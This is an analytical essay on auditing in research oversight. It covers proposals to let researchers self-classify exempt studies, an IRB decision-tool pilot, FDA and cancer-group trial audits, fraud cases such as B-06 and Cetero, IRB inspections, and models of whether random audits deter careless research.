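It is hard to see how voluntary monitoring would deal with a researcher who deliberately misclassified a study. The committee's protection for researchers who act in good faith implies that others could be penalized, but someone would first have to discover the misclassification.

The National Research Council committee's proposal was the closest to the HHS plan and filled in several of its gaps. It would have excused a study only if its procedures posed no more than minimal informational risk and a plan for protecting the data was already in place. A wide range of studies would still qualify. The committee's examples include an anonymous survey of students' mental health history, an anthropologist's two-year study of rail passengers and transport officials in an East Asian city, and a game in which a volunteer wrongly believes the other player is human.

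Researchers would file a form and wait one week. The board could check a small proportion of the forms to see whether the studies qualified, but only during that week. Each year a designated office would audit another small proportion at random. Researchers would learn that they were in the sample, and would get time to make changes or submit the study for review if the auditors found a problem.

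The committee wanted the regulations to limit the wait to one week because it thought boards tend to increase the level of review whenever the rules allow it. A one-week wait would be shorter than the 12-day median that AAHRPP later reported for exempt studies. The early check would also give some misclassified studies the protection of prior review, but only a few. If each check covered a random 5% of registrations, about 90% of studies would receive neither.

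The committee also proposed a more detailed form, on which researchers would name the people collecting the data and describe the subjects, their tasks, the method of consent, the risks and the data protection plan. Researchers would also have to keep laboratory notes or computer records for auditors to inspect. Auditors could use these to check whether researchers had done what they promised, which the HHS audit would seldom have involved.

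One registration could cover a whole series of studies as long as the risks did not grow. That saves paperwork, but auditors who checked 5% of registrations could examine far more or far less than 5% of the studies, depending on which registrations they drew.

The committee said little about punishment. It asked the enforcement office, OHRP, to explain the penalties for "flagrantly misclassifying research as excused", but did not suggest what they should be.

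### How the audits disappeared

In September 2015, HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published a formal proposal, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2015), in the Federal Register. It replaced the excused category with two other mechanisms.

The first was a list of exclusions, which would have taken some activities out of the Common Rule. Some, such as oral history, journalism and public health surveillance, would no longer have counted as research. Others, including many surveys and interviews, were low-risk activities that the agencies considered already subject to independent controls. Nobody would have had to check or approve an excluded study.

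For studies that were merely exempt, the agencies proposed a web-based decision tool. A researcher would answer questions about the study, and the tool would determine whether it was exempt. Institutions that chose to use the tool could treat its result as a "safe harbor", meaning that they could rely on it without having anyone else confirm it. At other institutions, someone who knew the exemption categories would have to decide. Researchers generally could not make this decision themselves, because of their conflict of interest.

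The safe harbor addressed the universities' complaint about liability much better than the 2011 plan had. But the tool would give the right result only if the researcher's answers were accurate, and the agencies no longer proposed audits to check them. They only asked whether audits were needed. They also proposed that institutions keep a record of each exemption, listing the study's name, the investigator and the exemption category. The Federal Register notice estimated that IRB offices would spend about 448,500 hours processing those records.

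About 280 people and organisations commented on the tool, and they split roughly in half. The agencies summarised the arguments in the preamble to the final rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). A large majority felt unable to judge a tool they had not seen. Some feared that researchers would enter misleading answers to get the result they wanted, while others pointed out that researchers could already do that in an ordinary application. Some thought the proposed categories were so subtle that even experienced board staff might struggle with them. Several doubted that the tool would protect a university from lawsuits, and some doubted that their institutions would allow it.

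The agencies recognised that "it was difficult to provide detailed feedback" without a tool to evaluate, and dropped both the tool and the requirement to record exemptions. They still believed that a well-tested tool could work, and promised a separate notice and another round of comments if they developed one.

The agencies also dropped the exclusions. According to the preamble, the activities on the list "are now either described as not satisfying the definition" of research "or are classified as exempt". The agencies also abandoned the standard privacy safeguards, which the 2011 plan had relied on in place of advance review. Without common security standards, someone had to judge each researcher's arrangements, and the final rule returned that job to the boards as limited review. A survey that links sensitive answers to named people may therefore need limited review before it starts, although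 under the 2011 plan it could have started as soon as the researcher filed the form.

| Version | Who classifies the study | When it may start | Required later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS notice, 2011 | The researcher | On filing a one-page form | Random audit of a small share, mostly of the form |
| National Research Council, 2014 | The researcher | One week after filing | Yearly random audit of a small share |
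| Formal proposal, 2015 | The researcher with a federal tool, or a knowledgeable person | Once the tool or person has found it exempt | None |
| Final rule, 2017 | Whoever the institution chooses | When the institution's own procedure allows, after limited review for some studies | None |

The final rule did leave room for experiments. It ended an option that had let institutions promise the government they would apply the Common Rule to all their research, whoever paid for it. Institutions can still apply the rule to everything as their own policy, but OHRP no longer oversees their privately funded research on the basis of such a promise. The agencies hoped that some institutions would try more flexible ways of overseeing low-risk studies that receive no federal money.

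### A trial of self-classification

The Federal Demonstration Partnership was already testing a decision tool when the agencies made their proposal. The partnership, in which 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions work to reduce the paperwork attached to federal grants, ran the pilot from 2014 to 2017. Researchers answered questions in an online "wizard" built on OHRP's flowcharts, and their universities classified the same studies in the usual way. According to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, the aim was to compare the tool's answer with that of an IRB staff member.

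The tool's developers described the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. Ten universities volunteered 542 cases, and researchers needed less than 15 minutes on average to get an answer. The wizard flagged roughly 30% of cases instead of classifying them, because they involved people such as children or prisoners, involved a relationship such as that between teacher and student, or needed a closer look for some other reason. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that the researcher had trouble with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". The remaining 264 cases, or 49%, went all the way through the wizard.

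The wizard's result matched the university's decision in about 214 of the 264 cases (81%). The developers found that in at least 10 of the disagreements the university had applied stricter criteria than federal rules required, and in up to 23 the researcher had misunderstood the exempt categories. They calculated that agreement might have reached 94% without those 33 disagreements.

It seems fair to discount the 10 cases in which the university went beyond the federal rules. Discounting the researchers' mistakes is less reasonable, because a university that adopts such a tool will rely on similar researchers to answer similar questions. Clearer wording might prevent some of the errors, but the pilot did not test that. Adjusting only for the university's stricter rules gives about 224 matches out of 264, or 85%, which is probably the better estimate of how the original version would have performed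 in use.

More important than the overall score, the pilot also showed that the wizard did not adequately screen for studies that collected sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug abuse, together with identifying details. The developers revised it to refer these studies to a board, along with studies that collected identifiable data on explicit sexual behaviour, mental illness, immigration status or personal finances. These are largely the surveys that HHS would have excused in 2011, relying on its security standards.

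Other changes added safeguards to the tool. The new version covers only surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data. The disqualifying questions come first, and in a demonstration the tool turned a researcher away in less than four minutes. It also records the studies that researchers classify themselves, so that a board can monitor them later. An auditor could use that record to see which answer had produced a wrong classification, and a university could rewrite a question that many people misread.

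### What agreement with a board can show

A tool can agree with a board often without being able to tell risky studies from safe ones, so an agreement rate of 81% doesn't establish that the tool is accurate. If boards would call 90 of 100 studies exempt, a tool that always answered "exempt" would agree with them 90% of the time and miss all 10 studies that needed review.

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. If the tool and the board each called 80% of studies exempt but chose them independently, they would agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

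kappa = (0.81 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.41

On this scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 80% is invented, and a different share would give a different kappa, so the headline figure alone cannot show how well the wizard distinguishes between categories of study.

A second difficulty is that the board may be wrong. HHS cited studies in which different boards had required different levels of review for the same project, so they cannot all have been right. Let *a* be the share of studies that the tool classifies correctly and *b* the share that the board classifies correctly. If there are only two possible answers and the errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

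agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

With agreement fixed at 81%, the tool's accuracy depends on the board's:

| If the board is right in | then the tool is right in |
|---|---|
| 100% of cases | 81% |
| 95% | 84% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 85% | 94% |
| 81% | 100% |

The pilot's result is therefore consistent with a mediocre tool and a perfect board, or with the reverse. Their errors are probably not independent. The tool follows OHRP's flowcharts, and board staff presumably rely on the same guidance, so an ambiguous category could lead both to the same error. If both made the same error in 10% of cases, they would both be right in 71%, and the tool's accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 90%.

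Comparing the tool with the board cannot settle this. Independent experts would have to classify a sample of the studies again, including some on which the tool and the board agreed, because the two could both have made the same mistake.

If a tool wrongly sends a harmless survey to a board, the researcher loses a few weeks, but if it wrongly excuses a study from review, subjects lose a protection. The 81% figure counts both errors as disagreement, so it doesn't show how many studies the wizard would have wrongly excused.

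Another study looked more directly at research wrongly exempted from review. Of the 313 approved protocols it examined, 60 had been classed as exempt, and 10 of those (about 17%) had needed review. If the 60 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 28%. The figure measures misclassification rather than harm, since a misclassified study may hurt nobody.

Errors that common would be easy to find by sampling. If one in six studies were misclassified, 19 random audits would have a 97% chance of finding at least one, provided the auditors recognised it.

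### Who answers for a wrong classification

Even without a federal tool, some institutions now let researchers determine for themselves that a study is exempt, as the 2017 rule permits. These include the University of California campuses at Irvine and Merced, and Teachers College in New York.

A university that lets researchers classify their own studies takes on the risk that COGR described in 2011. Since neither the safe harbor nor SACHRP's proposed shift of responsibility to researchers became law, the university has to decide for itself how many classifications to check and what to do when one is wrong. The National Research Council proposed giving researchers time to correct the study or submit it for review, which works well if the project is still recruiting. But a short survey may be long finished by the time of a yearly audit. The university can then make the researcher secure or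 destroy the data and require prior review of the next study, but the people who answered the survey have already taken whatever risk the board would have considered.

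## Audits of clinical trials by US regulators and cancer research groups

The random audits outlined in 2011 never began, but auditors have checked US clinical trials since the late 1970s. This is the longest record of auditing research. Regulators added these audits to prior approval. Before a trial of a new drug starts, an ethics board must approve it. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, must also send the trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. The record therefore shows what auditors find and miss, but not how researchers would behave if they could start without permission.

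The FDA considers audits less important than its review of a trial's plan beforehand. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007) criticised the agency's inspections. In its response, the FDA described that advance review as the most important step in protecting subjects.

### How an auditor checks a trial

During a trial, staff at each hospital or clinic (a "site") copy selected facts from patients' medical records onto standard forms for the sponsor, which combines the forms from all sites into the results. In an on-site audit, the auditor checks each reported item against the original record, such as a hospital chart, a laboratory printout or a signed consent form. If a form reports that a patient's cancer had not returned by March, the chart should contain a scan or a doctor's note from about that time.

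An FDA inspection usually takes several days, according to *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015). Inspectors check that the researchers followed the trial plan, that patients gave informed consent and that a board had approved the study. They may also compare the doctor's notes with the data sent to the sponsor. Inspecting a US site took 70 hours of work and cost $7,350 on average, according to the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), part of a workshop report. To help decide where to send inspectors, FDA reviewers compare sites with one another and look for inconsistencies over time.

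Comparing two sets of records exposes copying errors and unsupported claims, but it is less reliable when somebody has falsified the originals. In one trial that Seife examined, a researcher allegedly fabricated patients' chest X-rays, according to FDA documents.

Sometimes there are no original records to check. *Policing Research Misconduct* (O'Leary, 2015) retells a case that an FDA official described to the Senate in 1979. An investigator known as Doctor 31 told inspectors that he had taken his data on a picnic and lost them when his rowboat capsized. The inspectors found that he had invented the accident, the data and his medical credentials.

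### Every hospital, but only a few patients

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), a federal agency, runs many of its trials through cooperative groups, networks of hospitals that follow the same trial plans. The groups began auditing their hospitals on site in the early 1980s. *The scientific data audit system of the Cancer and Leukemia Group B* (Weiss, Vogelzang and colleagues, 1992) reports what one group's audits found.

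The group audited each of its institutions in three cycles. Its 459 audits covered more than 2,300 patients and uncovered two cases of scientific impropriety. The group had completed 691 audits by 1992.

The rate looks a little higher when counted by institution. The 459 audits over three cycles work out to about 153 institutions, so if the two cases came from different places, about 1.3% of institutions had one. Auditors may also have missed some cases. If a hospital had falsified one patient record in ten, a random selection of five would include a false one only 41% of the time. Selecting fifteen records over three audits would raise the chance to 79%, but the auditors would still have to recognise the falsification.

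Weiss and colleagues called better compliance with trial plans and administrative rules a "more worthy result" than catching misconduct. Audits plausibly improved compliance, since an auditor who finds an unsigned consent form can explain the problem and check again in the next cycle. But the group audited every hospital, so it had no unaudited ones for comparison, and some of the improvement may have come from experience or from the other checks that cooperative groups make.

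They acknowledged that the audits used up scarce research money and investigators' time, but recommended the system as a model for other clinical research. For anyone copying the system, it matters that every hospital could count on an audit in every cycle. The group saved money by reading only a few records at each one. Others have proposed auditing ordinary laboratory data too.

### What FDA inspectors find

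The FDA set up its inspection programme for clinical trials in 1977. O'Leary reports that between then and 1990, the programme's routine data audits found flaws in 10–20% of studies and serious misconduct in about 2% of cases. The 2% figure is five times the cancer group's rate per audit. But the two programmes selected what to audit differently and may have defined misconduct differently, so the gap doesn't prove that misconduct was more common in drug trials.

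The agency now puts each inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means inspectors found nothing objectionable. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found violations too minor for a sanction, and "official action indicated" means the violations justify one. The table uses figures from the Institute of Medicine; McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney's *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (2025); and the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*.

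| Inspections | Number | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investigators, 1997 | 302 | 40.3% | 56.3% | 3.3% |
| Routine inspections for drug applications, 2017–2023 | 2,836 | 81.2% | 18.5% | 0.3% |
| US and foreign investigators, fiscal 2024 | 609 | 79.5% | 18.1% | 2.5% |

The middle row leaves out for-cause inspections, which produce most of the FDA's serious findings. Even so, minor violations seem to have become much less common since 1997. McGuire and colleagues, who work at the FDA, suggest that electronic records and remote monitoring now help sites correct errors as they happen. Another possible reason is that the agency has become more lenient. Its headquarters makes the final decision, and it agreed with inspectors in only eight of the 26 routine inspections after which they recommended official action.

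Inspectors also normally announce routine inspections in advance. A site can use the notice to find missing signatures and tidy its files, which helps the trial but makes the inspection a poorer guide to how the site usually works.

### Which sites the FDA inspects, and when

The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that the FDA inspected 1% of trial sites between fiscal years 2000 and 2005. It had to estimate because the FDA had no complete list of trials or sites. According to Psychiatric News, a later federal review of trials supporting approved drugs found that the FDA inspected 1.9% of their US sites and 0.7% of their foreign sites in fiscal 2008, although more than 75% of the patients were overseas. These rates are close to the tax authority's 1.1% audit rate for individual returns.

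The FDA tends to inspect the sites that contribute most to a trial's result, often because they enrolled the most patients, rather than choosing sites at random. In 1997 the agency approved 37 drugs of a new type after inspecting 180 US sites, or about five per drug. If one of a trial's 157 sites were falsifying data, five random visits would have a 3% chance of including it. Visiting the largest sites is more likely to include the dishonest site if it is large, which is also when its data could change the result. But inspectors are then very unlikely to visit a small site, though its patients need protection just as much. Because the sites aren't chosen at random, the figures in the table also can't be generalised to all investigators, as the Institute of Medicine points out.

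Inspections usually come too late to help the people in the trial. About three-quarters of those between 2000 and 2005 were surveillance inspections, which mostly cover completed trials. Inspectors verifying data typically arrive two or three years after the trial ends. Late inspections can still protect future patients by keeping false data from influencing a drug's approval.

Penalties were rare too. CenterWatch, a trade publication, reports that the FDA found serious problems at trial sites 348 times between 2000 and 2005 and disqualified investigators 26 times, or about once for every 13 findings. If the agency had chosen sites at random and spotted every serious problem, the chance that a site with such a problem would be inspected and its investigator disqualified would have been about 1 in 1,300. By the deterrence condition, a penalty that unlikely would hardly worry an investigator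 with much to gain. The real chance was presumably higher, because complaints bring inspectors to suspicious sites.

Formal disqualification could take two to four years in the 1990s, and the investigator could continue running studies in the meantime. The Institute of Medicine describes six investigators who had committed serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. None of the companies that used these investigators reported them to the FDA. The companies left the bad data out of their results but did not close the sites, and no regulation required them to tell anyone.

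### Findings that never reached the journals

Seife, who teaches journalism at New York University, wanted to know whether doctors who read about a trial would learn that inspectors had found serious violations. He collected documents on 421 inspections that the FDA had put in its most serious class. The FDA had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101 of the roughly 600 trials in the documents. He linked 57 published trials to specific violations, and 22 of those trials involved false information.

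Those trials produced 78 journal articles, and three of them mentioned what the inspectors had found. For 59 of the 78, the inspection had finished at least six months before publication, so the researchers usually had time to mention the findings. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the violations. His sample depends on which names the censors missed, so 3 in 78 is not a precise rate for all trials, but there is no obvious reason why those names would belong to unusually secretive researchers.

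Some of the omissions were serious. FDA inspectors visited 16 sites in a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban and gave eight the worst rating, and the agency considered the entire study unreliable. The published articles do not mention these problems. In a chemotherapy trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's impaired kidneys and liver, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher pleaded guilty to fraud and criminally negligent homicide and was sentenced to 71 months in prison, but none of the articles about the trial mentions the crime.

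European inspections have had just as little effect on journals. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* (Terré, Becker and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 articles on drugs that European regulators had refused or whose makers had withdrawn their applications. Only one article addressed the inspection findings, and none had a later correction that did so. Most of the articles appeared before the regulators' public reports and couldn't have cited them, but the journals could have added corrections afterwards. Regulators had doubted the reliability of the data behind 26 of the articles, which had a median of 135 citations.

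An audit protects the people who rely on a study only if they learn of the audit's findings. Regulators used the findings in their own decisions, while doctors and other researchers continued to read the original articles.

### Falsified records in a breast cancer trial

Trial B-06 provided evidence that many women with early breast cancer could safely have just the tumour and some tissue around it removed (a lumpectomy), followed by radiation, instead of losing the whole breast. The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, another of NCI's cooperative groups, ran the trial. Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St. Luc Hospital in Montreal, enrolled about one in six of its patients. Between 1977 and 1990 he falsified records in several of the group's trials, mostly to admit women who did not meet the entry rules.

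The fraud went undetected for about 13 years, until 1990, when staff at the group's headquarters noticed conflicting dates in a patient's records. The cooperative groups had been auditing their hospitals for much of that period, so the auditors either missed the false records or did not examine them. The public learned of the fraud only in March 1994. By 1 April, The Cancer Letter's *Second Irregularity In NSABP Data Found; Fisher Takes Leave As Group's Chairman* had reported another problem in the group's data, and a congressman planned a hearing.

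NCI then sent auditors to 37 other sites in the trial. *The National Cancer Institute audit of the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project* (1995) reports that they checked the data on 1,554 of the 1,809 women enrolled outside St. Luc. For each woman they compared five items with the original records, including her treatment, any recurrence of the cancer and whether she had survived. Of 7,770 items, they verified 97.5%, could not verify 1.6% and found that 0.9% did not match the records. The share they could verify was similar in all three treatment groups, which matters because errors concentrated in one group could have made a treatment look better than it was.

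The group reanalysed the trial without the St. Luc patients, and the audit confirmed that the remaining data were adequate, so the medical conclusion could be saved. However, the auditors found written consent dated before surgery for only 1,098 of the 1,554 women. Another 210 had signed after surgery, 137 had signed undated forms, and for 109 the auditors could not confirm consent. Some of these women may have agreed orally before surgery, but the audit came many years too late to give a choice to any who had not. It also came too late to help women at St. Luc whom the trial's safety rules should have excluded.

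The FDA faced a similar problem with a cancer drug that the Institute of Medicine does not name. After approving a new use for it, regulators discovered that one of 157 major sites had falsified data. The drug still appeared to work without that site, but the agency wanted to know whether the fraud was isolated. Its statisticians calculated that the result would remain significant unless they removed the data from all 15 of the most influential sites. They used this ranking to decide where to look:

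- all of the four most influential sites
- two-thirds of the next 11
- one-third of the remaining sites with more than 50 patients
- 15% of the 129 sites with fewer than 50 patients

The 41 full audits included ten sites inspected for cause. Inspectors reviewed every subject's records at each site, concentrating on 13 items that mattered most for judging the drug's benefit. The drug still showed a significant benefit when statisticians excluded every site with any discrepancy. The audit took place ten years after the events, and the agency considered it too expensive to repeat for every application.

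In both cases, the findings held up because many other hospitals had independently collected the same kind of data, which a single-site study would not have.

After the B-06 scandal, the Society for Clinical Trials, a professional association, set up a subcommittee on auditing. The subcommittee concluded that audits alone could not ensure sound data, so *Guidelines for quality assurance in multicenter trials*, by Knatterud, Rockhold and colleagues, proposed standards for quality assurance in general. FDA staff drew a similar lesson from their own large audit, calling good trial design, including random assignment and blinding, the best defence against fraud.

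### About 100 drugs and one laboratory

Cetero Research tested drugs for other companies. Many of the tests at its Houston laboratory compared a generic drug with the original by measuring how much of each reached the blood. Chemists must also run control samples through the measuring machines. If the controls give a wrong reading, the chemist must discard the run, record the failure and start again.

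Cetero paid its chemists by the number of runs they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income by doing extra runs. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reported evidence that some chemists substituted control readings from other runs. Data from failed runs could go into a second filing system hidden from inspectors.

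Patrick Stone, an FDA inspector, had visited Cetero's laboratory many times over the previous decade. Other laboratories gave him piles of records of failed tests and adjustments, while Cetero's records looked almost free of errors. When he found gaps, the company often produced the missing data later. Stone said afterwards that the inspectors should have asked why something was always missing.

An employee, rather than the routine visits, uncovered the fraud. Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the machines, reported it to the company in April 2009, four years after the earliest tests that the FDA later questioned. He called the FDA that June but then stopped cooperating, and Cetero itself told the agency about the allegation. Inspectors came to investigate in May 2010, when the company handed over files from about 1,400 drug trials. In July 2011, more than six years after the first suspect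 tests, the FDA told Cetero that five years of its data were unreliable.

About 100 drugs had won approval at least partly on the strength of the laboratory's work, and 81 of them were generics. The FDA could not tell from its own files which drugs were affected, because most applications were on paper, so it had to ask the manufacturers. Its final agreement with Cetero, in April 2012, set out what had to happen to tests that had supported an application:

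| Date of the original test | Required repair |
|---|---|
| April 2005 to February 2008 | New analysis of stored blood if still usable; otherwise a new study |
| March 2008 to August 2009 | Independent audit of the data |
| September 2009 onwards | None |

Retesting the stored blood was the cheapest way to correct the results. An auditor with only the laboratory's paperwork could have shown that it was unreliable, but could not have found the correct results. Where the blood had spoiled, researchers had to give the drugs to new volunteers. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, pointed out that this carried some risk.

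A year after the agreement, the FDA had received the required material for 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21. It had found no differences between the generics and the originals and no sign of harm to patients, and neither had Scientific American found evidence of harm. The FDA left all the drugs on the market during its review and declined to name them, while its European counterpart withdrew seven medicines that Cetero had tested. The FDA's decision seems to have done no harm, but if a badly matched blood thinner had been among the 100 drugs, patients would have taken it for years before anyone repeated the test.

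### Inspections of the ethics boards

The boards that approve trials are also subject to audits after the fact. According to GAO's 2023 report, OHRP, the HHS enforcement office, completed 88 inspections between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, which reached roughly 5% of the boards it oversees. Fifty-nine of these inspections were for cause. OHRP completed one routine inspection in 2018, one in 2019 and none in the next two years. Only three or four of its staff worked on compliance.

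OHRP officials told GAO that their recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems. GAO replied that this might be because OHRP had done so few inspections. If one board in ten had a serious problem, two random inspections would have only a 19% chance of finding one.

The FDA inspected more boards than OHRP but looked at less in each. Its inspectors review up to three studies per board, while OHRP sends a team of eight to ten people, examines 30 to 50 studies and watches the board at work. OHRP found violations by the board in 52% of its routine inspections, while the FDA placed 4% of its inspections in the most serious class. The two figures aren't directly comparable because OHRP's includes lesser violations, but quick inspections could still be missing a good deal.

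Both agencies choose boards partly by how many studies they review. OHRP does not verify these figures, and some are wrong. One organisation with eight boards reported the combined total for each of them, so every board looked far busier than it was.

In 2009, GAO tested boards more directly. Its investigators invented a medical device and asked three independent boards to approve a study of it, and one did. They also registered a fictitious board with OHRP. Submitting a fake study tests the quality of a board's decisions, whereas the FDA's warning letters to boards most often concerned inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

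In 2023 GAO recommended that the agencies assess every year whether they inspect enough boards, and that they find ways to measure how well boards protect subjects. HHS agreed. The FDA reports that its board inspections have since risen from 48 in fiscal 2022 to 71 in 2023 and 86 in 2024, and that it also carried out 17 remote reviews of boards in 2024. The inspection numbers are still well below the earlier average of 133 a year, although the FDA had expected to do fewer inspections if each was broader. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* counts around 650 FDA research inspections of all kinds in fiscal 2021 and more than 1,000 in 2024.

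Much of this increase looks like recovery from the pandemic, when travel restrictions stopped most inspections. A later GAO report, described in CenterWatch's *Retention of BIMO Investigators a Major Inspection Issue for FDA*, found that inspectors were still leaving and that training a replacement could take up to a year. The FDA has also published new guidance on how it conducts inspections, but according to The FDA Group, a consultancy, a law required the guidance and it creates no new obligations. The increase does not show how many inspections would be enough, and the FDA's figures do not cover OHRP, where the shortage was worst.

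## Whether random audits change behaviour

Rare random audits can replace prior approval only if the threat of being audited changes how researchers behave. The records of clinical trial audits can't show whether it does, because every hospital in a programme faced much the same threat. Comparing people who face more audits with similar people who face fewer gives better evidence. Economists have made such comparisons among road builders, factories and employers, but scientists have mostly argued about audits without testing their effects.

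### Proposals to audit laboratory data

In the mid-1970s Leslie Glick proposed that independent firms audit research data much as accountants audit a company's books. An auditor would check a sample of a laboratory's results against its notebooks and raw measurements. In *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices*, Glick looks back on 40 years of promoting the idea, partly with the biochemist Adil Shamoo, who took it up in 1987 after congressional hearings on scientific fraud.

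According to Mervis, in *Random Audits Of Raw Data?*, Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, doubted that fraud was common but wanted audits as a first step, to collect data. In 1988 he suggested that groups of journal editors audit submitted papers at random. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, also quote Edward Huth, then editor of the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, who thought scientists would "willingly accept random audit of their work by the government" in return for eligibility for federal grants.

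In *Fraud*, the microbiologist Bernard Davis opposed audits of research. He argued that science rests on trust among scientists, that nobody had clearly shown a substantial rise in fraud, and that Congress was overreacting. He thought the best-known case, involving the biologist David Baltimore, was one of normal error. He acknowledged that audits run by scientists might keep government inspectors out and replace impressions of fraud with hard facts, but he still wanted scientists to resist them strenuously.

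His doubt about the amount of fraud is a reason to run, at least once, the audit Rennie wanted, since a single random sample could estimate the rate without creating a permanent inspectorate. The point about trust is harder to answer, because nobody has measured how much routine suspicion would harm honest laboratories.

Glick also argued that audits would save money. In 1992 he estimated that 10–20% of US research and development involved questionable practices, such as misrepresenting data, and that audits would halve that share for about 1% of the research budget. On a national budget of $150 billion, audits costing $1.5 billion would save $7.5–15 billion. The halving matches what happened in clinical trials after the FDA began its data audits, where serious deficiencies fell from 12% to 6% between 1977 and 1989. But other changes in those years may explain part of this. Glick also counted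 all the money spent on a questionable project as wasted, although some of these projects presumably still produced useful results.

The audits would pay for themselves if they prevented waste equal to 1% of the budget. Glick contacted 15 biotechnology companies in 1993 and found that nine had voluntarily allowed data audits. Eight of the nine reported questionable practices, and two of those eight also reported fraud. A company that agrees to an audit may already suspect a problem, so these figures are weak evidence about other laboratories.

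### A simulation of competing laboratories

Barnett and colleagues wanted to know how many audits it would take to keep careless research from spreading. They adapted a computer model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which 100 laboratories compete to publish. Each laboratory has an effort level, *e*, between 1 and 100. In every round it may test a new hypothesis, and one hypothesis in ten is true. Laboratories that make more effort test fewer hypotheses but make fewer errors:

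chance of testing a new hypothesis = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

chance that a false hypothesis tests positive = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × e)

All the laboratories start with an effort of 75. At that level, they test a hypothesis in 62.5% of rounds and wrongly confirm 5% of the false hypotheses they test. A laboratory at the minimum effort of 1 would test a hypothesis every round and wrongly confirm 67% of the false ones.

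Laboratories in the model earn credit for every positive result, true or false. After each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten of the survivors, and the one with the most credit starts a new laboratory with the same effort level, occasionally with a small random change. Careless laboratories publish more and so start more new ones, even though no laboratory in the model decides to cheat.

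Without audits, the false-positive rate rose to the maximum of two-thirds in all but one of 500 simulations. In *Association of Random Audits of Researchers With Improved Overall Quality of Research*, Barnett, Graves and Zardo describe this as a world where most positive findings are wrong. Of every 100 hypotheses in the model, ten are true and 90 are false. At the maximum rate, laboratories confirm eight of the true ones and 60 of the false ones, so 88% of positive findings are wrong, up from 36% at the start.

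Barnett and colleagues then added audits. At regular intervals an auditor examines the whole record of one randomly chosen laboratory with at least 50 papers, and closes the laboratory if its false-positive rate is in the worst third. An audited laboratory raises its effort by 5 points, and so do its parent and child laboratories, which Barnett and colleagues assume will worry about being audited next.

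The table shows how often audits prevented the collapse in quality. Every row from the fifth down changes one setting of the version that audits 1.35% of papers.

| Version of the model | Simulations that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| No audits | 0.2% |
| 0.59% of papers audited | 18.0% |
| 1.35% of papers audited | 71.4% |
| 1.94% of papers audited | 95.0% |
| Audits never close a laboratory | 90.0% |
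| No laboratory raises its effort after an audit | 0.4% |
| Only the audited laboratory raises its effort | 5.3% |
| Only its parent and children raise their effort | 42.6% |
| All of them raise it by 1 point instead of 5 | 100% |
| All of them raise it by 10 points | 9.3% |
| Laboratories start with an effort of 50 | 0% |

Barnett and colleagues estimated that auditing 1.94% of papers would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. These figures do not match their stated assumption that one auditor, paid $105,000 a year, could review ten papers a month. At that rate, an audit would cost $875, or about $17 per published paper. A cost of $169 per published paper implies that each audit takes an auditor a whole month. Both figures are small compared with the cost of most research, but the higher one would require ten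 times as many auditors.

### The assumption behind the simulation

Closing bad laboratories hardly matters in this model. Audits almost always fail to prevent the collapse if they close the worst performers but no laboratory raises its effort, whereas 90% of simulations avoid it if laboratories raise their effort and none are closed. The result depends on assuming that an audit improves the later work of the laboratory and its relatives, so the simulation can't be evidence that audits change behaviour, though it does show how few audits might be enough if they do.

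The size of the improvement also matters. Laboratories that raise their effort by 10 points publish so much less that careless rivals overtake them. An audit system could fail for the same reason if it made researchers much slower while funders went on rewarding the number of papers.

The initial level of effort matters even more. The audits never worked when it was 50, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 7.3% instead of 5%. Barnett and colleagues concede that research today may have low effort and high error rates, in which case audits would have to be far more numerous than they estimated.

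Barnett and colleagues also assumed that auditors could tell which of a laboratory's published findings were false. Random errors of about 20% in the auditors' counts did no harm, because each audit covered at least 50 papers. In a more realistic version, audits were rarer, the gains in effort were smaller, and auditors looked for visible mistakes, which appeared in a quarter of the papers with false findings. These audits prevented the collapse in 52.8% of simulations and cut the average number of false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. The number varied from 4.2 to 34.9 with audits and from 12.3 to 41.5 without.

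In the model, no laboratory undergoes a second audit. Barnett and colleagues point out that a real laboratory that could not be audited again would have less reason to keep up its effort.

### Road projects with a guaranteed audit

In an experiment reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested the threat of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Before building began, 283 of the villages learned that the government's audit agency would audit their project. The other 325 kept their usual chance of being audited, about 4%.

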